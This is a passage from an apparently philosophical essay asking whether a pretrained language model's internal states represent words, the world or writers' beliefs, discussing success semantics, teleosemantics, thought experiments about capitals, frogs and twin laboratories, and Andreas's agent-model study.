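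Williams also starts from the difference between the model's output and the actual next token, but concludes that pretraining favours "statistically probable continuations". The arithmetic of training gives some support for this move from the actual token to a share or a probability. The network computes a score for each token and turns the scores into probabilities. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability *p*, each training step pushes its score up in proportion to 1 − *p* when "Canberra" comes next, and down in proportion to *p* when it doesn't. If "Canberra" comes next seven times in ten, the pushes balance at *p* = 0.7, because seven upward pushes of 0.3 equal three downward pushes of 0.7. So the shares explain where training leaves the model, even though the actual token explains each push.

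The training share works less well for longer contexts. A whole page of text often occurs only once in a corpus, so the word that follows it has a share of 1 and every other word has a share of 0. A model that matched these shares exactly would have memorized the corpus, and the shares would not show which word is likely to follow a new page. We could count similar contexts together, but we would then have to say which contexts are similar, which is a large part of what the model has to learn.

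The source probability avoids this problem because it also covers contexts that happen not to be in the sample. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) gives a simple picture of such a source. Each text comes from a speaker with a particular set of beliefs, which affect what the speaker writes next, and the corpus mixes speakers with different beliefs. Suppose that 70% of speakers think that Canberra is the capital, that 30% think it is Sydney, and that they all write what they think. A document begins with a remark about seeing the Opera House in the capital, which the second group is ten times as likely to make. The source probability of "Sydney" later in that document is then

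(0.3 × 10) / (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.81.

The document's writer, however, has one opinion or the other. If she thinks the capital is Canberra, her continuation is "Canberra", although "Sydney" was the better guess. Her continuation can also differ from her belief. If she knows the answer but is writing dialogue for an ignorant character, she will write "Sydney". And if she types "Canberra" and an editor changes it to "Sydney", the actual token differs from her continuation.

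Memorised text separates the meanings in another way. If a thousand websites have copied a brochure that wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital, a model given the brochure's opening lines may assign "Sydney" a probability of 0.99. This is an excellent prediction for the next copy of the brochure, but it may be a bad one for a new text that happens to begin with the same lines. Whether it matches the source probability depends on whether we count copying as part of the source.

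When the model generates text, there is no actual token to predict. If we count the token that the program picks as the one that "came next", the model's expectation of "Canberra" helps to make itself true, and a model that always gave one token a probability close to 1 would hardly ever be wrong. It seems better to treat the prediction like a bet on a cancelled race, which the bettor neither wins nor loses. The source probability is still defined here, provided that the source could have produced the model's words.

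A defender of the corpus-directed reading can therefore take truth conditions to concern either the actual next token or its probability under the source of the text. The first option follows most directly from the loss, but it leaves a model's states without truth conditions when the model is generating text. The second covers nearly every case and makes sense of a forecast of 0.7, but no single success depends on the source probability, and the defender has to say what the source of a few trillion words from the internet is. The argument about guarantees, which comes next, depends on the first option.

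### The demand for a guarantee

On Whyte's formula, a true belief guarantees the success of the actions based on it. Simon Blackburn denied that any fact could guarantee success. In a passage that Nanay quotes, he points out that an agent who is right about one thing may still have "an indefinite amount of rubbish in her head" to misdirect her. She may also face obstacles that she has never thought of. Comparing many actions helps to separate the effect of one belief from the effects of others, but it doesn't remove the obstacles.

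Robert Brandom argued that ignorance of an obstacle can make an action fail just as error can, as when Anna doesn't know that the cupboard door is locked. Whyte handled this case by adding a belief that nothing will get in the way, which he called a "no-impediment" belief.

Nanay's objection to this belief amounts to a dilemma. If the belief is only what Anna needs to believe to set off, it may be just the belief that she has a chance of success, and its truth then guarantees only a chance. If the belief is whatever else must be true for her trip to succeed, its truth guarantees success by definition.

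Dokic and Engel tried to find a middle position between these options by making the extra beliefs implicit. When Anna succeeds in opening the door, her experience would justify her in concluding that it was not locked, even if she never considered it. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, objects that this works only when she succeeds. To preserve the guarantee, the theory needs her to have a false belief when she fails, but failing to open the door does not justify her in believing that it was unlocked.

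González de Prado Salas nevertheless thinks that the charge of emptiness is too quick, because comparing actions can separate a belief from some obstacles. Suppose a cook believes that the water in a pot is boiling. Rotten pasta would spoil the cooking, but the cook could still use the water to set a thermometer to 100°C. Salt would make the thermometer setting wrong but would not spoil the pasta. Comparing the two actions therefore removes both obstacles from the content of the belief. Very low air pressure, however, would spoil both actions, because the water would boil at a much lower temperature. We could look for a third action that low pressure does not affect, but all three may share another obstacle. On this view, the difficulty is that we can never be sure we have separated the belief from every obstacle.

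This objection seems to help the corpus-directed reading. Suppose the state behind "Canberra" were about Australia, and true if Canberra is the capital. Its truth would not guarantee a good prediction, because the writer may be mistaken or lying, or may write "a planned city" before naming the capital. To get a guarantee, we would have to add that the writer knows the capital, means to name it at this point and spells it correctly, and that nobody changes the word afterwards. With enough of these additions, the condition amounts to "Canberra" coming next. The corpus-directed reading starts with that condition, so it has no obstacles to exclude.

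But this counts in favour of text only if the theory needs a guarantee, and both Blackburn and Nanay dropped that requirement. Blackburn proposed that part of a representation refers to a thing if, when actions based on the representation succeed, they typically do so partly because of something about that thing. Predictions of "Canberra" often succeed partly because the city is the capital, which is why so many people wrote its name. They also succeed because of the word on the page. Whether the representation refers to the city or to the word therefore depends on how much the explanation of success should include, and González de Prado Salas doubts that there is any principled way to decide that.

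Nanay requires only that a correct representation make success more likely. González de Prado Salas tests this on a frog that shoots its tongue at a fly. If the frog is in the Northern Hemisphere, it is more likely to catch the fly if the fly is there too, but that is hardly what the frog represents. Choosing the condition that raises the chances *most* does not help, because that condition would also have to rule out gusts of wind and falling leaves. Similarly, a prediction of "Canberra" is more likely to succeed if Canberra is the capital, or if the writer teaches geography. The condition that raises its chances most is that "Canberra" comes next, and nothing else has to be ruled out. Choosing the condition that raises the chances most therefore gives a simple answer for the model, but since it gives the wrong one for the frog, a defender would need some other reason to trust it.

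### Whether the content is trivial

That answer is also suspiciously neat. An output that favours "Canberra" succeeds, by the definition of the loss, when "Canberra" comes next. Saying that the state behind it represents "Canberra" as coming next may therefore just be saying that the state represents its own output as a success. Any theory that ties content to success could treat every belief this way. On such a theory, Anna's belief as she goes to the kitchen could be that this trip will get her a biscuit. If that belief is true, she succeeds whether or not the door has a lock. But it differs from the belief that there are biscuits in the cupboard, which she could also use to answer a guest.

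González de Prado Salas accepts that the link between truth and success holds trivially for beliefs of the form "my action will succeed", but sees no clear way to extend it to ordinary beliefs. Dokic and Engel discuss a related objection from Paul Horwich. If Anna believes that going to the cupboard will get her a biscuit, and she goes, then her success follows logically from the truth of her belief, without any special theory of content. Dokic and Engel reply that there is still a substantial link between belief and action. The model's counterpart to Anna's belief would be that favouring "Canberra" will give a low loss, which is true exactly when "Canberra" comes next.

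The charge that content only restates success is strong against output states, the last internal states before the probabilities, but it is not quite right. "Canberra" and "Sydney" are different words, so the states that favour them have different truth conditions, and we can find out which is true by reading the document, without calculating any loss. González de Prado Salas also allows that a success condition can help us identify a content even when the two are linked by definition.

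Such a content explains very little about why the prediction was good, however. Saying that the model expected "Canberra" and "Canberra" came next does little more than restate the success, and it leaves out why the model so often favours the right word. Peter Godfrey-Smith argued that success-linked theories in general tie content too closely to success for content to explain it. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* defends these theories on the ground that attributing content does allow good explanations of success. That defence is more promising for a state that contributes to many different successes than for one whose content we read off a single output.

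An earlier state can contribute to different predictions. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* explains that earlier states affect the prediction only through the last layer's state for the last token. Suppose a state forms at "Australia" in "The capital of Australia is" and helps to favour "Canberra". Suppose the same state also forms in "The drive from Sydney to the capital of Australia takes about", where it helps to favour "three", the usual number of hours to Canberra. Its content cannot be that one particular output will succeed, because it contributes to different outputs, which succeed under different conditions.

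It is less clear what those conditions have in common. A defender of the corpus-directed reading can list them ("Canberra" comes next in one context, "three" in another, and so on), but the list does not explain why a single state should help with all of them. The pattern would be better explained by saying that Canberra is the capital, or that the writers think it is, but neither guarantees any particular word.

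The list does not guarantee success for an earlier state either, since later layers may ignore the state or use it badly. This is Blackburn's "rubbish in the head" problem again, inside the network. So the corpus-directed reading guarantees success only for output states, whose content is close to trivial. Earlier states can have more interesting content, but for them the guarantee no longer gives a reason to prefer the corpus-directed reading.

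Williams describes a possible model in which the two kinds of state would differ. When the context suggests that the writer is bad at geography, the model starts from a state that corresponds to the real capital and then adjusts its answer away from the truth. Suppose this state helps the model rule out "Canberra", which raises the probability of "Sydney" from 0.4 to 0.6. If "Sydney" comes next, the state has reduced the loss from 0.92 to 0.51. It has contributed to a success, although "Canberra" did not come next and the state did not favour it in this context. A truth condition that mentions only the word "Canberra" would leave out the state's role here.

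Williams adds that a model might have no such state. It might go directly from country names to the city names that usually accompany them, in which case content about words would be enough. If this model and one with the state gave the same probabilities, they would have the same loss.

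## What philosophers have concluded from training on prediction alone

Williams's two models can have the same loss because pretraining rewards only the fit between a model's probabilities and the text. Several philosophers have drawn different conclusions from this premise about pretraining. Some conclude that a pretrained model's states represent words, not things. Others allow that the states may represent things but deny that they are beliefs. A third conclusion is that the sentences a model produces mean nothing.

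None of these arguments starts from Ramsey's formula or Whyte's. Butlin and Williams come closest, because they think what a state represents depends on how it helps a system to succeed. But they take their account of success from teleosemantics, the family of theories, including Papineau's, on which a state's content depends on its function. The other arguments rest on the nature of belief, on speakers' intentions or on the norms for using scientific models.

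### From a linguistic task to linguistic content

In 2021 Butlin asked whether GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, could understand a sentence such as "I have a rash". Understanding it requires a concept that refers to rashes, so GPT-3 would have to be able to represent them. For Butlin, a state represents something only if its function is to carry information about that thing, and the parts of a system get their functions from how they help the whole system perform its own. GPT-3's function is to produce likely continuations of texts. For that it needs to represent which words have occurred, in what order, and which words tend to follow them. Butlin concludes that it can represent the words "skin", "red" and "rash", but not skin or rashes.

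The argument does not depend on GPT-3's lack of eyes and hands. Butlin thinks that a medical chatbot could represent a red patch on a user's calf even if, like GPT-3, it dealt only in text. Its job would be to diagnose the user, and misrepresenting the patch would make the diagnosis worse.

GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions on a trivia test correctly, which might suggest that it represents more than words. Butlin replies that if GPT-3 can say who was king of England immediately before John, it may represent that John succeeded Richard I, or only that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. Butlin prefers the explanation about sentences, partly because one would expect GPT-3 to repeat common misconceptions. This reason is weaker than it looks, because a model with states about both the kings and popular mistakes would also repeat the mistakes wherever people usually make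 them, in order to get a low loss.

In Butlin's view, people's use of GPT-3 to find things out about the world does not give it a content-determining function beyond language. Butlin distinguishes an artefact's proper function, the intended performance that guided its making, from an expedient function, a use that had no influence on its form. Propping a door open is an expedient function of a dictionary, because this use does not explain why the dictionary has the entries it has. Butlin holds that only proper functions determine content, because content is supposed to explain dispositions that some process of selection has shaped. Answering questions is an expedient function of GPT-3, because people put it to this use only after training had shaped its dispositions.

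The inference most open to doubt is from what predicting text requires to what the model's states represent. Someone with a table of every context and its likely continuations could predict text without knowing anything else. No model can hold such a table, though, and states that reflect kings and capitals might be an efficient substitute. Butlin grants that inferences from a system's function to its contents are uncertain.

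*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, examines whether language models have the history of selection that teleosemantics requires. It similarly concludes that the features of pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics (facts about which words appear together). Butlin thinks that a system that cannot represent rashes cannot understand "rash", but the ICML paper holds that understanding does not require states directed at the world.

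Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, uses the premise to argue against teleosemantics. The theory gained its credibility by explaining representation in animals that had to feed and flee, and Cojocariu thinks it loses its explanatory force for systems that people select for linguistic adequacy. If so, a history of successful text prediction would not show that a model's states represent things, or even words.

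Philosophers who use teleosemantics reach different answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and training kept the state because it carried that information. They suggest tentatively that text prediction alone can sometimes meet this condition, most plausibly in narrow domains such as board games. They disagree with Butlin about what training selects for, and the fact that the loss depends only on text does not settle that disagreement.

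### If Poland moved its capital

Williams imagines that Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. Nobody retrains the language model, so it still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". Most people also still write "Warsaw", because the news has hardly spread. The model now fails if its task is to name the capital, but it still succeeds if its task is to produce the most likely next token.

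Suppose that 95% of new texts with this opening continue with "Warsaw" and 5% with "Kraków". A model that gives the two words probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 has an average loss of about 0.20. If someone updated the model to swap these probabilities, its average loss would rise to about 2.85.

The case separates the two tasks but does not show which one the model has. To decide this, Williams relies on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that a system's successful outcomes are those that helped to establish its dispositions, for instance through feedback in learning. Pretraining does not discourage the most likely continuation when it happens to be false. The model's task is therefore to produce probable continuations, and "Warsaw" still counts as a success.

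Here a model can succeed at one task while failing at the other only until the news spreads. Once people write "Kraków", a model that still favours "Warsaw" fails at both. A defender of the world-directed reading can add that people wrote "Warsaw" because it was the capital, so that fact is part of the history that shaped the model, much as the food value of flies is part of the history of a frog's habits.

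Unlike Butlin, Williams does not go on to conclude that the model represents only language. The task determines what counts as success but not whether the model achieves it with a state that corresponds to the real capitals, and Williams proposes an experiment to find out. Such a state could represent Warsaw as the capital, which would be false after the move, and still keep contributing to successful predictions. Ramsey's chicken cannot have a belief that is false and useful in this way. Describing the model like this requires something besides predictive success to give the state its content. For Williams, part of what gives it content is that the relations among the model's states match those between real countries and their capitals.

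### Intentions and norms of use

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) consider the words a model produces. They imagine a woman, Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window", though everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Her listeners could easily interpret her words as true, but most people would judge that she said something false, so her intention must help determine what "bat" means. If a system produced the same sentence with no such intention, there would be no fact about which kind of bat the word meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, since any string of letters could have meant something else.

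Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that the relevant intentions and beliefs may be implicit, so a speaker need not be able to put them into words. But developers train language models from start to finish to predict tokens. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that any implicit beliefs the models have are about statistical correlations between tokens, that any implicit intention is to predict the missing token, and that neither would make "bat" mean an animal.

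Their own account of implicit belief makes this step harder. On that account, an implicit belief about a system consists of internal units that correspond to the things in the system and vary with their properties. A model could have units that correspond to cities as well as units that correspond to tokens, and one would have to look inside it to find out. They also say that the network encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever meaning is intended, but this is true only of the initial list. The network's layers revise that list, so a sentence about caves and a sentence about cricket can lead to different internal states.

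In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant treats a language model as a model in the scientist's sense, like a map or the equations for a pendulum. A map of Lisbon is still a map of Lisbon when someone misuses it to get around Brussels. Ruyant infers that the norms for a model's proper use determine what it represents, regardless of what a particular user does with it. Those norms come from the model's makers, from institutions or from established practice.

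Suppose that a language model continues "Venus is a" with "planet". The output might represent a kind of astronomical object or an English word. Ruyant gives three reasons for choosing the word:

- Many tokens are only fragments. Some models split "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired", and a fragment of a word does not stand for a fragment of a thing.
- The makers train the model on texts. If they had wanted a model of the world, they would have used data about the world, as people do when they train a model on molecules.
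- The makers call it a language model.

The point about fragments proves too much, because it would also apply to written English, which describes planets even though the letters of "planet" do not stand for parts of a planet. The name is weak evidence too, so the argument depends mostly on the choice of training data, and this again relies on the premise that Butlin and Williams use.

Ruyant's conclusion still differs from theirs, because developers select their training text. They remove duplicate paragraphs, exclude texts that contain blacklisted words, and filter out texts too unlike trusted sources such as Wikipedia. Ruyant concludes that the model represents a class of *appropriate* linguistic production that its makers have constructed. On this view, a made-up fact in the output is not a defect in the model, because its makers did not design it to be accurate about the world.

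This conclusion is about the whole model as a tool that people draw inferences from. It leaves open what the model's internal states represent. Someone could agree that a language model is, for its users, a model of text and still think that one of its internal states is about Venus.

### What a state represents and what makes it defective

States that represent the same thing can have different standards of correctness. A state's standard of correctness is what it must achieve in order not to be defective, and for belief the standard is truth. Thomas Hofweber and colleagues introduce the idea in *Are language models rational?* with the example of two people, one who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant and one who believes it. Both represent the same thing, but if neither is a chef, only the belief is defective.

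Hofweber and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that a pretrained model's states represent the world. They argue that the model's function is to match the probabilities of tokens in its training data, and that its internal states serve that function. A state is therefore defective if it contributes to the wrong probabilities, and functions correctly if it contributes to the right ones, even if it is false. Because truth is not the standard of correctness for such a state, it is not a belief.

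They apply this even to a model that predicts text using an elaborate picture of the world. An inaccurate picture might be simpler and predict the text better. For instance, a state that represents the sun as travelling round the Earth could be good enough to predict most of what people write about sunrises and shadows, in which case nothing would be wrong with it, even though it would be false.

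The argument also applies to consistency. Hofweber and colleagues say that people's beliefs ought to be consistent because they are supposed to fit a world that contains no contradictions. A training corpus contains many, so a pretrained model that favours "Canberra" in one document and "Sydney" in another is reproducing a disagreement between writers, and requiring it to be consistent would make it fit the data less well. Several of these philosophers, including Hofweber and colleagues, Williams, and Coelho Mollo and Millière, think that further training in which people reward truthful answers can change the conclusion.

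The table separates content from standard of correctness in five cases.

| State | What it represents | What would make it defective |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia | Australia | Canberra is not the capital |
| Anna's daydream that she is prime minister of Australia | Anna and Australia | Something other than its being false |
| A proofreader's belief that the page says "Sydney" | The page | The page says something else |
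| A pretrained model's state, as Hofweber and colleagues describe it | Australia | It makes the predictions worse |
| A state that favours "Canberra", on the corpus-directed reading | The text | "Canberra" does not come next |

In the last case, truth and fit to the text coincide, so the argument of Hofweber and colleagues counts against beliefs about Australia but not against beliefs about text, like the proofreader's. They could answer that the state's standard is still fit to the data, which happens to agree with truth here. But then they would need to explain what more a standard of truth would involve, since no case would distinguish the two standards.

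Their useful but false picture of the sun also conflicts with success semantics, if success means low loss. On that theory, a state that reliably helped to predict sentences about sunrises would be a true representation, presumably of what people write, rather than a false representation of the solar system.

Another objection is that a model's parts may have standards of their own, even if the model's job is prediction. A car's job is to carry people, but its fuel gauge is judged by whether it shows how much fuel is left. A gauge that shows half a tank when the tank is empty is defective, even if nobody drives the car that day. Similarly, if a state helps prediction by tracking which cities are capitals, it might be defective whenever it fails to track them, whatever the next token turns out to be. Hofweber and colleagues can reply that the gauge's accuracy matters only because of how drivers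 use it. If drivers ran out of fuel less often with a gauge that read slightly low, a manufacturer might fit one on purpose, and drivers wouldn't consider it faulty. This reply works for small errors, but it is less convincing for a gauge whose reading is unrelated to the fuel level. Likewise, a state that didn't track capitals at all couldn't help prediction in the way the objection supposes.

### Two laboratories with the same text

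Hofweber and colleagues allow one way pretraining alone might produce beliefs. If developers choose the training text because it is true, and training on true text is part of the model's purpose, the model's states may acquire the aim of truth, though training on text that merely happens to be true is not enough.

Suppose two laboratories download the same collection of documents, which happens to contain no false sentences. The first wants a truthful model, so its staff check every sentence, intending to delete any falsehoods, and find none. The second wants a lot of text quickly and checks nothing. Both then train identical networks, with the same starting weights, on the same tokens in the same order, and end up with the same final weights.

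On Hofweber and colleagues' view, the checking laboratory's model may have beliefs and the collecting laboratory's model has none. Yet the two models give the same probabilities in every context, each training step produced the same loss in both laboratories, and no experiment on the models could reveal which laboratory trained which model.

Donald Davidson's story of Swampman, which Landau and Keren (2026) apply to machine learning in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raises a similar problem. Lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being. If content depends on history, Swampman's states have no content, although he is physically identical to someone whose states do. Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no content when he is created, but thinks they would gain it as he interacted with his surroundings and learned from the results.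 This answer does not distinguish the two models, because both have already learned from identical feedback. Their histories differ only in why people kept the sentences.

Such a difference can matter for artefacts. If two identical strips of steel are 29 centimetres long, and one was meant to be a 30-centimetre ruler and the other a bookmark, only the ruler is defective. So it is not absurd to think that two identical models have different standards of correctness. But the ruler's standard comes from what its maker wanted, and it is odd to think that beliefs could depend on that. If they did, the checking laboratory could deprive its model of beliefs by losing interest in truth the day before training, even though the numbers in the model would be the same.

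The claim seems more plausible if the checking changes the corpus. Suppose the original collection contained many false sentences, such as ones that name Sydney as the capital, and the checking laboratory deleted them. The collecting laboratory bought an archive that happened to lack the same sentences. Both again have identical text and identical weights. But the checking laboratory's corpus lacks the sentences because they are false, while the other lacks them by chance, so their falsity helps to explain only the first model's weights. The histories now differ in what caused the weights and not just in what people had in mind. Williams relies on a similar distinction when asking whether training discourages a false output because it is false.

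Even so, deleting falsehoods does not make the log loss a measure of truth. "The capital of Australia is" has many true continuations, including "Canberra" and "inland". If the document continues with "Canberra", putting probability on "inland" raises the loss just as putting it on "Sydney" does. Training in both laboratories rewards a model for predicting which truth the writer went on to state.

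Real corpora fall somewhere between the two laboratories. The filters that Ruyant describes favour texts that resemble Wikipedia, so a falsehood written in the style of an encyclopedia would pass them. Developers who use such a filter may care somewhat about truth, but Hofweber and colleagues admit that the exact requirements are unclear and do not say how much developers would have to care.

Success semantics gives the states of the two laboratories' models the same truth conditions, because the same states contribute to the same predictions, and those predictions succeed in the same circumstances. The states therefore represent the same things in both models. If only the checking laboratory's model has beliefs, the difference must lie in what makes the states defective.

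## Arguments that successful prediction gives internal states content about the world

On the corpus-directed reading, a state's truth condition comes from the token the training program scores each prediction against. But one internal state can contribute to predictions in thousands of texts that may have little in common except that they describe the same thing. Several philosophers think some of a pretrained model's states could therefore be about that thing, or about what the writers think of it, even though training rewards only accurate prediction.

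### One state in two kinds of text

In the corpus with two answers, 70% of the texts continue "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" and 30% with "Sydney". Suppose half of these texts are atlases, which always have "Canberra", and half are chat pages, where 40% of writers put "Canberra" and 60% put "Sydney". The overall share of "Canberra" is still 70%.

A model that ignores the source can do no better than an average loss of 0.61 nats. A model that can tell an atlas from a chat page gives "Canberra" a probability close to 1 in atlases, where its loss is almost zero, and 0.4 in chat pages, where its average loss is

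−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.6 ln 0.6) ≈ 0.67.

Over both sources it averages half of that, about 0.34.

A model that predicts text from two sources could have a separate pattern for each source. It could instead have one state that links Australia with Canberra, which is active for both sources, and another that reflects how careful the writer is. The two designs could give exactly the same probabilities. If researchers found the shared state inside a model, would it be about Australia or about two patterns of text?

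In this one context the state could easily be about the word "Canberra". But the same state might also help to predict other words, such as "three" in the sentence about the drive from Sydney.

A defender of the corpus-directed reading can list these predictions, but the list gives no reason to expect the state to help predict text from a new source. Someone who takes the state to be about Australia would expect it to help predict airline timetables too if they were added to the corpus.

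Besides a list, another alternative to content about Australia is that the state could be about what careful writers treat as the capital. This would also lead us to expect it to help with timetables. To distinguish the two kinds of content, we need a case in which the careful writers are all wrong. For example, every atlas might give a mountain's height as 2,300 metres because of an old surveying error, when the real height is 2,200 metres, and people on chat pages might copy the atlases. A state that favours "2,300" would then lower the loss on both atlases and chat pages, and one that favoured the real height would raise it.

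Comparing the uses of a language model's internal state can show that the state is not about a single word, but not whether it is about the world or about what well-informed people write. Suppose atlases print the wrong height for a mountain, and a state helps the model predict the printed figure. If such states are about mountains, this one is false but useful. That is reasonable if content belongs to a whole system of states. The states for thousands of other mountains help because they match the real heights, so this one could be a wrong entry in a record of heights. But the system could also be a record of what atlases print, which would fit the other cases equally well and this one too.

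Real text sometimes contains traces of facts that none of its writers noticed. For example, walkers might post readings of about 2,200 metres from their own altimeters even though every writer believes the atlas. A state that matched the real height would help to predict those readings. Content about writers' opinions cannot explain why a state helps to predict such traces.

### The comparison with evolution

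Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, and the model might track the truth as a means of doing so. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that training for prediction does not show that a model has no use for truth, because a system's goal does not determine how the system achieves it. Evolution favoured the ancestors who left the most descendants rather than those with the most true beliefs, yet people track the truth about some things, some of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a physics textbook, whose words would be easier to predict with some grasp of physics.

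Evolution works on random mutations, whereas the training program calculates which way to move each weight. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this difference matters, since in both cases the system has its parts because of what those parts contributed.

A more important difference between evolution and pretraining is how accuracy contributes to success. A monkey that misjudges the gap between two branches falls, even if every other monkey would have made the same mistake. A model that links Australia with the wrong city does worse only if the error makes some text harder to predict. Evolution can therefore correct an error that everyone shares, but pretraining can do so only if the text contains something like the walkers' altimeter readings.

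Evolution does not always favour truth either. People who will be hurt in a fight can still benefit from believing that they won't be. So the comparison with evolution gives no general reason to expect a successful predictor to track the truth. Herrmann and Levinstein claim only that the hypothesis is worth taking seriously, and they accept that language models may have no states that resemble beliefs.

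They also call human truth-tracking a "byproduct" of evolution, a word that could mislead in a theory of content. The thumping noise a heart makes as it pumps blood is a byproduct that does nothing for the animal, so making it is not one of the heart's functions. Likewise, on any theory that ties content to success, a match between a model's states and the facts gives those states content only if the match is part of the reason the model's predictions are good.

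### Proximate and ultimate functions

Coelho Mollo and Millière try to show that successful prediction can give a language model's internal states content about the world. They distinguish the model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from its ultimate functions, the broader goals it achieves by predicting tokens. Describing real situations accurately would be an ultimate function. If training gave a model this function, a state could misrepresent the world even when the model predicted the next token correctly.

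Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that pretraining can select internal states because they carry information about the situations behind the text. Their reason is that descriptions far outnumber the situations they describe. Suppose that a corpus gives the capitals of 200 countries in 50 different wordings. A model that memorised every sentence would have to store 10,000 sentences, but one that stored the capitals and the wordings separately would need only 250 items. Because a network has a limited number of weights, training favours the second method.

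Using one state to predict many sentences saves space, which explains why a model would do it, but the saving does not require states about countries. A list of 200 pairs of names, such as "Australia" with "Canberra", is as short as a list of 200 facts about capitals. The saving therefore does not show whether the state is about the city or its name.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's cautious claim about pretraining alone rests mainly on Othello-GPT, a network trained on the moves of a board game. Unlike most text, games have fixed pieces and strict rules. An earlier version of their paper relied instead on training with human feedback and on cases in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. In the final version (2026), they conclude more generally that language models can represent the world without cameras or bodies. Looking back on the paper later that year, they call training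 for accurate answers, rather than prediction alone, their "most straightforward" case.

They also suggest that a model's states might represent features of the world that people have no concept for. In the capitals example, a model might have a state for a country's best-known seat of power, which applies to Canberra and partly to Sydney. It would then be a mistake to ask whether this state is about the capital or the largest city.

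### The frog, the fly and the pond

Theories of function have to choose among several possible contents even for simple animals. A frog snaps its tongue at small, dark, moving things, most of which are flies. The state that triggers the snap could represent something small and dark, a fly, or food. Williams follows Nicholas Shea in asking which of these properties explains why frogs have kept the habit. Snapping fed frogs because the targets were flies, not because they were small and dark. So the state represents a fly, or food, and the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at an inedible pellet.

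Karen Neander also appeals to selection but disagrees. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe her view, the toad's state represents a small, dark, moving object, because evolution selected the state for responding to such objects. On her view, a toad that snaps at a pellet has represented it correctly but is unlucky that it isn't food.

Shea's test seems to favour the view that the model's states are about text rather than the world, because low loss preserves a habit of prediction. Someone who knows the context, the model's weights and the next token can calculate exactly how the training program will change the weights. Knowing which city is actually the capital would not change the calculation, so the text accounts for every update.

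This objection is powerful, but it has an implausible consequence if it assumes that a state always represents the nearest cause of success. Once we know which nutrients reached a frog's blood, learning that they came from a fly adds nothing to our explanation of the frog's survival. The frog would therefore represent the nutrients in its blood instead of flies.

A critic can reply that the city of Canberra doesn't correspond to the fly. A snap succeeds only if the fly is where the tongue lands, just as a prediction of "Canberra" succeeds only if that is the next word. The fact that Canberra is the capital is more like the pond where the flies breed. Frogs would have starved without ponds, but nobody thinks that the state that causes a snap represents a pond.

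That seems right for the state behind a snap, and for the model's output states. But a frog could have another state that varies with where the ponds are and leads it to a pond before it starts to hunt. It would be natural to say that this state represents ponds, even though only the flies feed the frog. Williams describes a similar case in rats. Rats have place cells, neurons that are each most active in a particular location, and the connections between them reflect which locations are next to each other. In several models of route planning, the rat uses these connections to find a short way to its goal. Food may reward the rat, but the cells represent places, because the match between their connections and the layout explains why the routes work.

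A pretrained model's states could be about real capitals in the same way, if the states' matching the capitals explains the model's success better than their matching the words does.

### Brains that predict their input

Defenders of the world-directed reading often reply that people have no direct access to the world either. Everything a brain learns about a cup reaches it as nerve signals from the eyes, hands and other organs. According to the theory of predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts these signals and adjusts itself to reduce its errors. The size of an error depends only on the prediction and the signal, so the signal accounts for every adjustment, as the token does in pretraining. If this prevented a model's states from being about cities, it should also prevent ours from being about cups.

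Philosophers who accept predictive processing disagree about how far the theory separates the brain from the world. Jakob Hohwy thinks the brain has direct access only to its own signals and has to infer their causes. Andy Clark stresses that the brain makes predictions to guide a body, whose movements change what it senses. Neither takes the theory to mean that the brain represents only its own signals.

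Hohwy's picture is more helpful for a pretrained model, which cannot move. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar point about a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two people on separate islands send each other messages by telegraph, and a very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It learns the patterns so well that it can cut the cable and answer in place of one of the islanders. Bender and Koller think it still could not know what the messages mean, since it has never seen a coconut or anything else on the islands. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that it could form hypotheses about what produces the signals, as scientists do about things too small to see. They don't claim that it would succeed, and they find it unclear whether the octopus represents a catapult that one islander invents.

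The comparison with the senses defeats one argument, that a system can represent only what it receives directly. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that people learn about quarks and ancient cities from books. But they admit that language models depend on people's words for everything, which is not true of any animal.

The comparison leaves out something more important for success semantics, which is that an animal needs more than accurate sensory predictions to succeed. If Anna reaches for a perfect hologram of a biscuit, her visual predictions have all been accurate, but her hand closes on air. Even if a machine also deceived her senses of touch and taste, her body would get no food. Food nourishes her whether or not she has predicted anything, so her success can depend on biscuits and not just on signals that usually come from biscuits. In pretraining, prediction error is the only measure of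 success. A brain that only predicted its signals, and gained nothing else from being right, would be in the same position as the model, and anyone who reads the model's states as being about text should say that this brain's states are about signals.

### What the writer believes

Words come from people, so a model could also improve its predictions by tracking what a writer thinks. Andreas (2022) develops this idea, which leads to the author-directed reading, in *Language Models as Agent Models*. He assumes that a writer's beliefs and desires produce an intention to communicate something, and that this intention produces the words. Suppose a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Almost nobody believes this, but to continue the sentence well, a model has to predict what else someone who did would believe.

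Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia with three kinds of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author and lists ten statements that the author believes. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles without author labels. When the network then generated articles, 31% were consistent with an A-type author and 33% with a B-type author, while the other 36% could only have come from an O-type author. Although the encyclopedia as a whole was contradictory, the network had learned to keep to one author within an article.

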